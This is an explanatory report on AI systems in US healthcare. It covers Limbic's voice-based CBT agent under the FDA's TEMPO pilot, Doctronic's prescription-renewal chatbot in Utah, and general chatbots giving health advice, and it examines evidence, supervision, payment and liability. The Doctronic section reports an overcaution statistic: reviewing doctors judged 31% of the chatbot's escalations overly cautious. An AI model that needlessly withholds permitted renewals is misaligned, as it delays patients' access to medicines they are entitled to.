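Unpacked, a telephone service from the company Limbic, provides therapy itself, whereas Grow Therapy presents its coach as a supplement to therapy. An AI voice agent delivers CBT to people with depression or anxiety who have Medicare, the US public insurance that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The FDA has not authorised Unpacked, but Limbic can offer it under a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect evidence about a product while patients use it. Limbic announced its selection for the pilot in August 2026 and planned to start the service on 27 August.

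### The AI's work and the clinician's

Patients need only a telephone, which can be a landline. Scheduled sessions last 20 minutes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Patients can also check in at any hour, according to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026). During a call, the AI asks the questions, chooses the exercise and responds to the patient on its own, and no clinician approves its words first.

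Limbic surrounds a general-purpose foundation model with its own software, which it calls a cognitive layer. According to Innolitics, the layer screens everything the patient says for risk, estimates their state of mind and writes a narrow prompt for the model. It then checks that the model's draft reply is safe and follows the prompt before the patient hears it. If the layer detects a risk, it routes the patient to a human instead of the model, whereas Therabot kept talking to people in a crisis.

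A patient with arthritis might say that she can't go on like this. The software has to classify the remark as a complaint about her knees or a sign of suicidal thoughts. If the software treats it as knee pain, the exercise continues, and a clinician may discover the remark only when reviewing the session.

Clinicians review patients' progress and session content, receive real-time safety alerts, and can adjust the treatment or take it over. They also handle the escalation if a patient is at immediate risk. Ross Harper, Limbic's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company keeps clinicians "in the loop". "On the loop" is more accurate, because patients hear the replies before any clinician has seen them.

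This account of the supervision comes from Limbic. Neither its announcement nor its pitch to provider groups, *Close your behavioral health gap. At no cost to your ACO*, gives the number of patients per clinician or how long someone takes to answer an alert at night. A clinician with 200 patients who each have one weekly session would need about 67 hours a week to listen to every session. She would have to rely on transcripts, summaries or the software's alerts, and could miss things for the same reasons as the therapists who supervise Grow's coach.

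Unpacked excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and frail people over 80. This keeps out many of the patients whom a bad reply could hurt most. But patients who had no suicidal thoughts at enrolment can develop them later, and their safety then depends on the alerts.

Responsibility is more concentrated than it was with Tessa. Limbic makes the software and has set up its own medical group, which employs the supervising clinicians and bills Medicare. It therefore could not blame a separate vendor for the cognitive layer, as NEDA blamed Cass. Limbic says a clinician remains responsible for every patient, but this is fair to the clinician only if the company gives her enough time to catch the AI's mistakes.

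### From application to authorisation

TEMPO stands for Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* explains who may apply. The manufacturer must be based in the United States, and its product must be nearly ready for use alongside outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises. The product must be for one of four groups of conditions:

- early heart, kidney and metabolic risks, such as high blood pressure or prediabetes
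- established disease of the same kinds, such as diabetes
- chronic musculoskeletal pain
- depression or anxiety

The FDA must not have already authorised the product for that use, and the product must not present a potential for serious risk to patients. MedTech Dive describes Limbic as a London company, but the FDA treats a manufacturer as American if it has a US legal entity and tax number and keeps its device records at a registered US facility.

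A company first submits a statement of interest, which names the device, its intended use and the legal requirements the company wants the FDA not to enforce. Evidence of safety is optional at this stage. The FDA then asks some applicants for more, including data showing that the device is adequately safe and reasons to expect a benefit. It may also ask for a plan to limit risks, goals for patients' outcomes and a timetable. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* points out that the FDA has not specified how much prior evidence is enough. Harper says Limbic sent more than 100 pages, including nine peer-reviewed studies.

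If the FDA selects the company, they work out which requirements the agency will not enforce. The most important is authorisation before sale. Others are the rules for investigational devices, which normally govern studies of unauthorised products, and the rules on informed consent and ethics board review. A company can also ask for relief from some quality-system rules, although the FDA generally expects participants to have a compliant system.

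The company may then offer the device only for care under ACCESS, a new Medicare payment model. It must collect and report data on how the device performs. The FDA also suggests interim reports on adverse events and new risks, perhaps every six months. Eventually the company should apply for 510(k) clearance or another authorisation, on a timetable it discusses with the FDA.

According to the FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), the effectiveness of the selected devices for their pilot uses has "not yet been evaluated by the FDA", so selection is not a finding that the product works. Innolitics infers that the agency has accepted the clinical evidence for Unpacked as sufficient to put it on the market, but this is true only in a weak sense, because the FDA asks applicants for no more than a reasonable expectation of benefit. A patient who hears that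 the FDA has "selected" a therapy could easily mistake that for a recommendation.

### The other participants

The pilot had four participants at the start of September 2026, and the FDA plans to admit up to about 40. Published accounts differ on which of the four use generative AI. *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, names Limbic and Cadence, while Innolitics names Limbic and Dexcom.

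| Company and product | Use in the pilot | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom, Glucose Health Program | Guidance from glucose and nutrition data; help with screening for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes | Yes, according to Innolitics; Becker's Behavioral Health mentions only "AI-driven insights" |
| Cadence, HypertensionOS | Helps clinicians start and adjust medication for stage 2 hypertension | Yes, according to Becker's Behavioral Health; Innolitics calls it "algorithm-driven" |
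| Limbic, Unpacked | CBT by telephone for depression and anxiety | Yes |
| SonderMind, Adjunctive Care Application | App for adults of 22 and over with moderate depression or anxiety, alongside therapy or medication | Neither source attributes it to the app |

The FDA selected Dexcom first, on 22 July. Dexcom gives people with prediabetes advice on behaviour that may help them lower their blood glucose. Cadence's software carries out routine steps in prescribing, within limits that clinicians set, so it resembles UpDoc more than Unpacked. MedTech Dive reports a retrospective analysis of more than 23,000 people whose blood pressure fell by an average of 7/5 mm Hg after 30 weeks with the software. Some of that fall may have happened without the software, because people often start treatment when their readings are unusually high.

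### Payment for improvement

Cooley's *Will TEMPO Accelerate Your Market ACCESS and Reimbursement?* (2025) explains that ACCESS pays providers according to whether patients reach defined health goals, not how many services patients receive. According to the FDA, the model runs for ten years, and its first group of providers began in July 2026. Limbic measures improvement in depression on the PHQ-9, as the Therabot trial did, and in anxiety on the GAD-7, as the Kai trial did. It tells provider groups that it earns money only when patients measurably improve. The groups pay nothing, and Limbic waives the patient's share of the cost.

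This has a clear advantage over paying per session, where a therapist earns the same whether or not the sessions help. A company that earns nothing from a patient who stays depressed has a reason to notice when the treatment is failing and bring in a clinician.

But the company also has a reason to limit supervision. Harper says that ACCESS rates are low and that the use of new technology to cut costs is "almost baked into the payment rate". A clinician's time is expensive whether or not it improves patients' scores, and the company's average outcomes would barely change if one patient in 1,000 came to serious harm after a missed alert.

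Payment for improvement can also reward recovery that would have happened anyway. In the Therabot trial, even people on the waiting list became less depressed. Limbic offers to search a provider group's insurance claims for the patients "who'd benefit most". This makes clinical sense, but a company paid for improvement would also gain by enrolling people at their lowest point, since many of them will soon feel somewhat better anyway.

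Limbic also measures the outcomes its income depends on. Patients may give more favourable answers to a service they like, even if nobody tries to influence them. Medicare could guard against this by having an outside organisation repeat the questionnaires with a random sample of patients.

### What Limbic's studies tested

Limbic's main study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. Researchers recruited 227 people with concerns such as low mood or worry, none of whom reported being at risk of harming themselves. They randomly assigned each person to one live session with a licensed CBT therapist, a general language model, or the same model inside Limbic's cognitive layer. Twenty-two clinicians trained in CBT then rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session.

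According to Innolitics, models with the layer scored an average of 4.5 on a standard scale of therapist competence, compared with 3.2 for the models alone, and outscored the human therapists. Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reports that 74.3% of sessions with the layer scored above the cutoff for the top tenth of human sessions.

The study used four foundation models, GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, which varied in quality on their own but performed similarly inside the layer. This is useful evidence on the effect of replacing the underlying language model, a problem that UpDoc's published change plan does not mention. If much of the therapeutic skill is in the layer, Limbic may be able to switch suppliers without changing the treatment much, though it would still need to test each new model.

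These are good results for the conduct of a single session. A clinician can judge from a transcript whether a therapist asked sensible questions and explained an exercise well, but not whether the patient was less depressed two months later. The participants were also volunteers with milder concerns than Unpacked's patients, who have clinically significant depression or anxiety.

Limbic also analysed 19,674 conversations from 8,920 users of its existing products, most of whom used a public wellbeing app in North America. Users with the highest exposure to the cognitive layer had a recovery rate of 51.7%, compared with 32.8% among those with less exposure. Because nobody assigned users to high or low exposure, this difference might have appeared even if the layer had no effect. People who were already recovering may have had more energy for the exercises, and people whom the software was not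 helping may have given up.

The tests of individual safety components are less reassuring. Innolitics reports that the component for detecting suicidal thoughts or a risk of harm to others had an F1 score of 0.69 on 2,626 messages. F1 combines recall, the proportion of dangerous messages that the detector finds, with precision, the proportion of its alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

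A score of 0.69 could mean that the detector finds 95% of dangerous messages and 54% of its alarms are correct, or that it finds only 54% of dangerous messages and 95% of its alarms are correct. The first detector would be tolerable with enough clinicians to check the alarms, but the second would miss nearly half of the dangerous messages. The model that checks outgoing replies for harm scored 0.73, which is just as hard to interpret. The datasets also seem to include messages that Limbic used to tune the models, so performance on new patients could be worse.

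*Voice delivery enhances the therapeutic relationship between patients and AI therapy agents* (2025), a Limbic conference paper, bears more directly on telephone therapy. It compares voice with text, and Harper says that patients formed a stronger alliance with the voice agent when the protocol was the same. As with Therabot, a good relationship with the software does not show that symptoms improve.

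None of these studies tested Unpacked itself, in which older patients take a full course of CBT by telephone while Limbic's clinicians supervise. But the studies do give reasons to expect some benefit, which is roughly what TEMPO requires.

### Learning from patients in treatment

The case for letting patients use Unpacked now starts from the shortage of therapy. Limbic says that 73% of providers across Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, cannot take new patients, and that older adults are under-represented among people receiving psychotherapy. A supervised service with plausible evidence may be a reasonable risk for people who would otherwise get no therapy, and who might wait years if Limbic had to finish a large trial first.

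Ordinary clearance doesn't guarantee strong evidence either. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. The researchers linked only 34 to registered prospective trials and found that only three had been evaluated for outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. TEMPO at least requires companies to collect data on patients' outcomes. The comparison makes the pilot look somewhat better than it should, though, because 78% of the cleared devices are for radiology, where the software usually helps a doctor read a scan and does not treat anyone.

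The pilot also follows some of the advice that the FDA's own committee gave the agency in November 2025. Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) reports that the advisers wanted developers to begin with clinician-supervised use and move towards semi-autonomous use only as the evidence allowed. The FDA is now considering more generally whether to accept greater uncertainty before a product is sold in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards.

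Consent is the most troubling part. People in a study of an unauthorised device normally have a legal right to be told that it is experimental, and an ethics board reviews the study before they join. Under TEMPO, the FDA may enforce neither requirement. A company can still explain this to its patients, but a signed form does not replace independent reviewers who can refuse permission or demand changes.

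The way Limbic recruits patients makes a clear explanation especially important. It offers to enrol them in their own physician's name, with the physician's approval. Patients have a period in which to opt out, and they receive no therapy unless they take the calls. But a free service offered in their doctor's name will look to many of them like established treatment. Before the first call, Limbic should tell patients in everyday words that the FDA has not checked whether the treatment works and that they will mostly be talking to software.

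It is also debatable whether an AI therapist for depression belongs in a pilot that rules out products with a potential for serious risk. Unpacked meets that condition only if its exclusions and alerts work. The exclusions also conflict with the views of the FDA's advisers, who wanted studies to exclude as few people as possible so that the results would reflect real risks. Limbic has good reason to be stricter with its first patients, but the pilot will produce little evidence about people with suicidal thoughts. That will matter if the company later wants to treat them, which is conceivable because Innolitics expects a gradual move to higher-risk uses.

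The missing comparison group is a more practical problem. The FDA asks applicants for performance goals and a statistical plan, but its published list does not include a control group. Data from Unpacked's patients alone cannot show how much of their improvement is due to the therapy. Harms are also hard to attribute to the therapy, because some people with depression will attempt suicide whatever treatment they receive.

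Limbic has already run a randomised trial comparing its software with digital workbooks, and an inexpensive trial would suit the pilot. Whenever more patients want to join than the clinicians can supervise, Limbic could randomly choose who starts immediately and who starts two months later. Both groups would fill in the same questionnaires. Medicare's records would show how many people in each group went to hospital or died, including patients who had stopped answering Limbic's calls.

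## Doctronic in Utah: renewing prescriptions without a doctor

Doctronic is an AI chatbot that renews existing prescriptions for people in Utah. It only decides whether a patient can have more of a drug, whereas Unpacked is a therapy programme. The state and the company, also called Doctronic, plan to remove the doctor in stages. In the last stage, the chatbot could renew a heart drug for 90 days without a doctor ever reading the request in at least nine out of ten cases.

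The pilot started in January 2026. About seven months later, it was still in its first phase, in which a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

### From pill bottle to pharmacy

Utah can sign a regulatory mitigation agreement under the Utah Code, which lets a company use AI despite a law that might otherwise prevent it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out each step of a prescription renewal.

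A patient about to run out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, creates an account, and an outside company verifies her identity. She photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and image-recognition software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name is hers. Doctronic then looks her up in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

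Next, the chatbot confirms how and why she takes lisinopril and asks whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, recent illness and blood tests, and checks her other medicines for interactions. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, the software approves another 30, 60 or 90 days and sends the prescription to her pharmacy, marked as AI-generated. If they don't, a doctor takes over. She or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. The renewal costs $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

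The chatbot may not start a drug or change a dose, so its decision is narrower than UpDoc's. But a fixed rule makes UpDoc's decision. The agreement describes Doctronic as several AI agents trained on medical protocols, and mentions no fixed rule that makes the final decision.

Doctronic can also miss things that the patient doesn't mention. Surescripts shows what pharmacies have dispensed, but not blood test results or doctors' notes. If a hospital doctor told the woman last month to stop taking lisinopril, her old prescription may still look active. The state's AI office recommends in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that Doctronic offer patients a choice between sharing their health records and having a free video appointment. Patients could decline both and still get their renewals.

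### Which drugs it may renew

The agreement lists 192 drugs and combinations. Some are fairly harmless, such as melatonin and vitamin E. Many are standard long-term treatments, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and diabetes tablets. The list also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. Controlled substances, injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics are excluded.

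The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It concludes that requiring access to health records would add little, because the drugs for which records matter most are already excluded. But in the same memorandum, the office asks for current laboratory results before patients continue on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, and for a blood test around the first refill of the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone. All four drugs were on the list, so the office's proposals weaken its argument in these cases.

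The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and adding questions about bleeding before each renewal of an anticoagulant. Reports differ on how many drugs the state has removed. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, mentions one, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports two.

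### What 250 reviews can establish

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes out |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The signed agreement requires doctors to check decisions before the prescription goes out for only 250 patients in total, whatever drugs they take. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, described a stricter plan in which doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each of the nine drug classes on the list, or 2,250 in all. Fierce Healthcare, on the other hand, describes a looser second phase in which the company checks only 10% of cases. The head of the AI office can amend the plan in writing, so it may have changed.

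Counting by class would make a difference because only five of the 192 drugs are in the class that prevents clots. If patients were spread evenly across the list, six or seven of the 250 would be taking one of them, which is too few to assess the risk of bleeding even if every decision was good.

If doctors checked 250 renewals of the same drug in the first phase and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 12 wrong renewals in every 1,000. At that rate, there would be a 5% chance of finding no errors in 250 renewals. Statisticians estimate this limit with the rule of three, which puts it at about 3/*n* after *n* cases without an error. The real limit is higher because the chatbot recommends renewal in only 72% of cases, so 250 requests would include about 180 renewals, which gives a limit of about 1.7%.

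Phase three would often miss rare mistakes. If Doctronic processed 10,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 was dangerous, ten patients a month would be at risk. A 5% sample would have about a 60% chance of including none of their renewals.

The agreement lists what the company must measure before it can advance, such as how often doctors agree with the chatbot, but sets no pass mark. Utah set specific thresholds for a later pilot, announced in October 2026, in which an app from Nolla Health writes first-time prescriptions for acne creams. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla must reach at least 95% agreement with reviewing doctors and must not miss any patient who should have gone straight to a doctor.

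Doctronic's agreement was for 12 months and could be extended once, by up to another 12 months. The first term ended in late October 2026, so the pilot needed an extension to continue beyond then.

### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results that the state published in May. The chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and doctors considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious. Multiplying these figures gives the share of all requests:

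| Chatbot's decision | Doctor's view | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Renewal appropriate | 65.5% |
| Renew | More information needed | 6.5% |
| Escalate | Escalation appropriate | 19.3% |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 8.7% |

In about 6.5% of all requests, the chatbot would have renewed a prescription when the doctor wanted more information. This is not an error rate, because a doctor who asks for a recent blood test has not found that the drug would harm the patient, and the result may well be normal. A second doctor who reviewed these cases usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

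The true error rate could also be higher than 6.5%. The doctors judged each case on the information the chatbot had gathered, so if it failed to ask about something important, the doctors would probably miss it too. The second doctor saw only cases in which the first had objected, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they may be prone to the same automation bias as other people who check AI drafts. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

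If Nolla's 95% threshold applied, Doctronic would fail on the one-reviewer measure (91%) but pass on the two-reviewer measure (97%).

Neither figure shows what happened to patients after their renewals. About three months into the pilot, the AI office reported on its pilot page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it knew of no serious safety incidents and that no disagreement between doctor and chatbot had carried more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". This is mildly reassuring, but doctors were approving every prescription at the time. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, which the office thinks are unlikely to harm ordinary users.

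Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, which would get some patients their tablets sooner. But a chatbot that refers fewer requests to doctors will probably also approve some that needed one, and the reviews so far cover the more cautious version. The AI office says it is in no hurry for this change.

The results also suggest that evidence from other settings may not carry over to prescription renewals. In its application, Doctronic cited its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its treatment plans matched the doctors' in 99.2% of cases. Doctors agreed with it less often on renewals.

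### The board's objection

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned about it only after it had started. They argued that every refill needs a new clinical judgement about dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one can stay on outdated treatment for years.

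The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and the board's role is advisory. It also criticised the board for acting outside a public meeting. Speaking for himself, the board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that the message had been "no, you don't have a say in it" (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

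The state's reply is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it doesn't answer the board's main concern, which is what happens when doctors stop reviewing each renewal. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote that agreement rates alone do not establish that the chatbot is safe to use independently, and urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician has to work out whether the drug is causing it.

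The two sides have since set up a joint working group, and Nolla met the board before its pilot began. A physician chosen by the board will oversee the review of Nolla's prescriptions, according to HealthDay.

### The case for access

Supporters of the pilot point out that running out of a drug is dangerous too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because patients do not take their medicines as prescribed. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment.

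The office also argues that ordinary renewals are less careful than the board implies. Covering doctors often approve batches of requests without looking closely at each one. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have never met.

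These comparisons are fair, but the office concedes that they are incomplete. A pharmacist sees the patient and may remember her. Past test results also matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic handles. The estimate of 125,000 deaths covers every reason for not taking a drug, including cost and side effects, so faster renewals can prevent only some of those deaths.

How much the service helps therefore depends on who uses it. It may provide tablets to patients who have no doctor and would otherwise go without. Patients with a good doctor save a phone call, but may lose the only conversation each year in which anyone asks about their kidneys. The pilot has not yet measured whether patients take their medicines more reliably.

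### Medical practice or medical device?

In the United States, the states license doctors and regulate medical practice, while the FDA regulates medical devices, including software. Doctronic uses software to do a doctor's job, so both the states and the FDA could claim authority over it. Its executives regard the chatbot as part of the practice of medicine and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought FDA permission. Some experts think the chatbot already falls under the FDA's authority.

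The FDA has not settled whether it will regulate the pilot. In January it told Politico that the pilot was outside its purview. By July the agency said it had authorised no AI chatbot but intended to take a restrained approach, according to The Insider, a Russian news site relaying the Associated Press. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, told Politico that the agency might defer to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or might step in later. If it stepped in, the chatbot's autonomy would be a factor in the risk scale the agency has proposed for generative AI devices.

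UpDoc, which adjusts insulin under a plan the patient's own clinician wrote, went through FDA review. Oddly, no public record shows any FDA review of Doctronic, which may eventually decide by itself whether someone stays on an anticoagulant.

Utah can't resolve this on its own. The agreement waives only state rules and leaves Doctronic responsible for any federal permission it needs. Holland & Knight says Utah's pilots also remain subject to the federal prescription requirement. That requirement may be why a doctor's name still appears on renewals she has not read.

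### Insurance and the small print

Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not take action against Doctronic for practising without a licence, or discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber. Injured patients keep all their existing legal remedies. Doctronic must cover any claims against the AI office or the division that arise from the pilot.

According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford University, argued in JAMA Health Forum that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. The agreement expressly preserves patients' rights but does not establish a right to compensation when the software makes a mistake. In *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello told Marketplace that courts have not decided whether a company like Doctronic has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription,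 mainly because the question has rarely come before them.

An injured patient could try a malpractice claim or a product liability claim. For malpractice, she must show that someone owed her professional care, that the care fell below what a competent professional would have given, and that this caused her injury. These rules were made for people, and a court would have to decide how they apply when no person made the decision. For product liability, she would argue that the software was defective, for example because it lacked an obvious safety question. She would not have to show a professional relationship, but the company could object that software is a service, not a product, and she would usually have to show that a safer design was possible.

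Doctronic's terms of service made both claims harder. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that they denied any doctor–patient relationship, said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At $4 a renewal, six monthly renewals cost $24, so the cap would normally be $200. The office asked the company to delete the malpractice clause and to lift the cap for renewals under the pilot. The state's slides for the board list updated terms "to clarify liability" among the changes to the pilot but don't give the new wording.

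The company also has malpractice insurance, which, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. This gives patients some protection, because a start-up may not have the money to pay a large claim itself. But liability insurance generally pays only what the company legally owes. If a court had enforced Doctronic's old terms, the policy could have paid patients almost nothing.

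Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Tuning the chatbot to approve more renewals might be an early example. The company's plan to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss to the list might be another, if the state does not require new reviews for them.

### One injury, several defendants

Suppose a man of 70 takes apixaban for an irregular heartbeat. His knee is sore, so he has started taking ibuprofen, which makes bleeding more likely. He bought it without a prescription, so Surescripts has no record of it. He tells the chatbot that his stomach has been a bit off. The chatbot treats this as indigestion and renews the apixaban for 90 days. Two weeks later he is in hospital with a bleeding ulcer.

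Doctronic, the developer, is the obvious defendant. In May the state proposed that the chatbot ask about signs of bleeding and painkillers like ibuprofen before every renewal of apixaban. If it never asked, the patient's lawyers could argue that the company was negligent or that the design was defective. If it asked and he said no, his case would be much weaker. The company could also argue that many doctors would have renewed the drug after the same conversation, and that stopping it would have raised his risk of a stroke.

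If the chatbot runs on another company's foundation model, he might also sue that supplier, but this would be difficult because he has no contract with it. The supplier would also argue that it sold a general tool and that Doctronic chose to prescribe with it. He would have a better case if an update had made the model worse at recognising symptoms, but to prove this he would need to know which version he had talked to. Doctronic must log every decision, but the agreement does not specifically require it to record the model version.

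Doctronic is itself the health service here, and it employs or contracts the doctors who take over escalated cases. That leaves less room for a dispute like the one between NEDA and Cass over Tessa. If a hospital had bought the software instead, the patient could accuse the hospital of choosing or monitoring it badly, and the hospital and Doctronic could blame each other.

The supervising doctor's position changes with each phase. In phase one she approved the renewal, so the patient can bring an ordinary malpractice claim against her. In phase two she reads the conversation after he already has the tablets. If she reads it within a day and doesn't call him, he can still argue that she was careless, but if he starts bleeding before her review, she could not have prevented it. In phase three she has probably never seen his case, so it is hard to say what she did wrong, even though her name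 may be on the prescription.

Phase three therefore removes the defendant whose duties are clearest, leaving the patient to sue a company whose duties no court has settled. The state could prevent this fairly simply by requiring Doctronic, before the pilot enters phase two, to carry a minimum amount of insurance and accept the same liability for each renewal as if one of its own doctors had approved it. The patient would still have to prove that the renewal was careless, but would not have to prove who had been careless.

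### Licensing software like a doctor

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He argued in Health Affairs that AI that works like a clinician should meet common standards before it practises, as doctors do. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services. According to The Insider, many of the bills draw on a template from the Cicero Institute, a non-profit whose founder, Joe Lonsdale, also co-founded the software company Palantir.

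Utah is considering a version of this. Under the model in the State of Utah's slides, the FDA would evaluate an AI system's training, the state would supervise the system through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then police it as it polices doctors. Doctronic's three phases already resemble a residency, though a very short one. In the same slides, the state asks the board to help assess about 40 proposals for new pilots, so negotiating a separate agreement with each company may soon become impractical.

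A licence would fill a gap by giving the state a standard to apply and a licence to revoke. It would also require deciding what the system must be able to do before it works alone. A licence alone would not compensate anyone, so a licensing law would still need to make someone liable and require insurance.

The comparison with doctors is weakest when the system changes, because a company can replace its model overnight, whereas a doctor is still the same person after she passes her exams. A licence would have to specify which changes require a new test, much as a predetermined change control plan does for a device.

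Discipline would also work differently. If a board suspends one doctor, her colleagues can usually take on her patients. A fault in Doctronic could affect everyone who uses it, and a suspension would stop all their renewals on the same day. The state would need doctors ready to see those patients before their tablets ran out, but many of the patients may have turned to a chatbot because they could not find a doctor.

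## General chatbots: personal health advice outside medical device review

Doctronic may renew only the drugs on its list, but a general chatbot such as ChatGPT has no such limit. Anyone can ask it whether a rash needs a doctor or whether to stop taking a tablet, and it writes an answer in seconds. No clinician has prescribed it or agreed a protocol for its answers, and nobody who knows the patient is likely to read the conversation afterwards.

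OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Users can connect their medical records and fitness apps, so a reply can take account of, for example, a recent cholesterol result. OpenAI says the product is not for diagnosis or treatment. But *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) points out that the company also designed it to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". Deciding how urgently someone needs care is called triage, and nurses usually do it in a clinic.

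### Who asks, and why

A poll by KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found that 32% of American adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, 29% about their physical health and 16% about their mental health. The poll surveyed 1,343 adults in late February and early March, according to SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*. In a later KFF (2026) poll, published in June, 29% said they used AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier.

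Most of these people also see doctors. PBS's *Why so Americans are using AI for health guidance* reports that about eight in ten adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year. But they often consult the chatbot first. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites KFF's finding that 41% of users said a major reason they used AI was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

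KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that about one user in five named cost or difficulty getting care as a major reason for using chatbots for health information. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* reports from the same poll that 40% of uninsured people had used AI for health information, compared with 31% of insured people. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) describes a separate Gallup survey in which 14% of recent users said they could not pay for a doctor's visit and 27% said they did not want to.

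Convenience matters too, especially for emotional problems. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) interviewed 24 frequent users about emotional support from chatbots, and all of them mentioned convenience.

### The legal boundary

In US law, software is a medical device if its intended use is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Labels, advertisements and the maker's other statements are the main evidence of that use. Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

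- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

A chatbot that advises patients fails the third and fourth conditions because a patient is not a healthcare professional. A cardiologist who reads "consider stopping the beta blocker" can check the reasoning against the guideline and the patient's history, but most patients cannot, even if the chatbot shows its sources.

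The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, saying it would exercise enforcement discretion for some software that gives a clinician a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The revision helped companies that sell to doctors but did not extend the exemption to advice for patients.

A chatbot that misses the exemption is a device only if it also has a medical purpose. Under its general wellness policy, the FDA leaves low-risk products alone if they only promote a healthy lifestyle. The maker may mention a disease only if it is chronic and it is well accepted that healthy habits help reduce its risk or impact. In January 2026 the FDA widened the policy to cover some wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure without piercing the skin, provided the maker offers the numbers for wellness and not for managing a disease.

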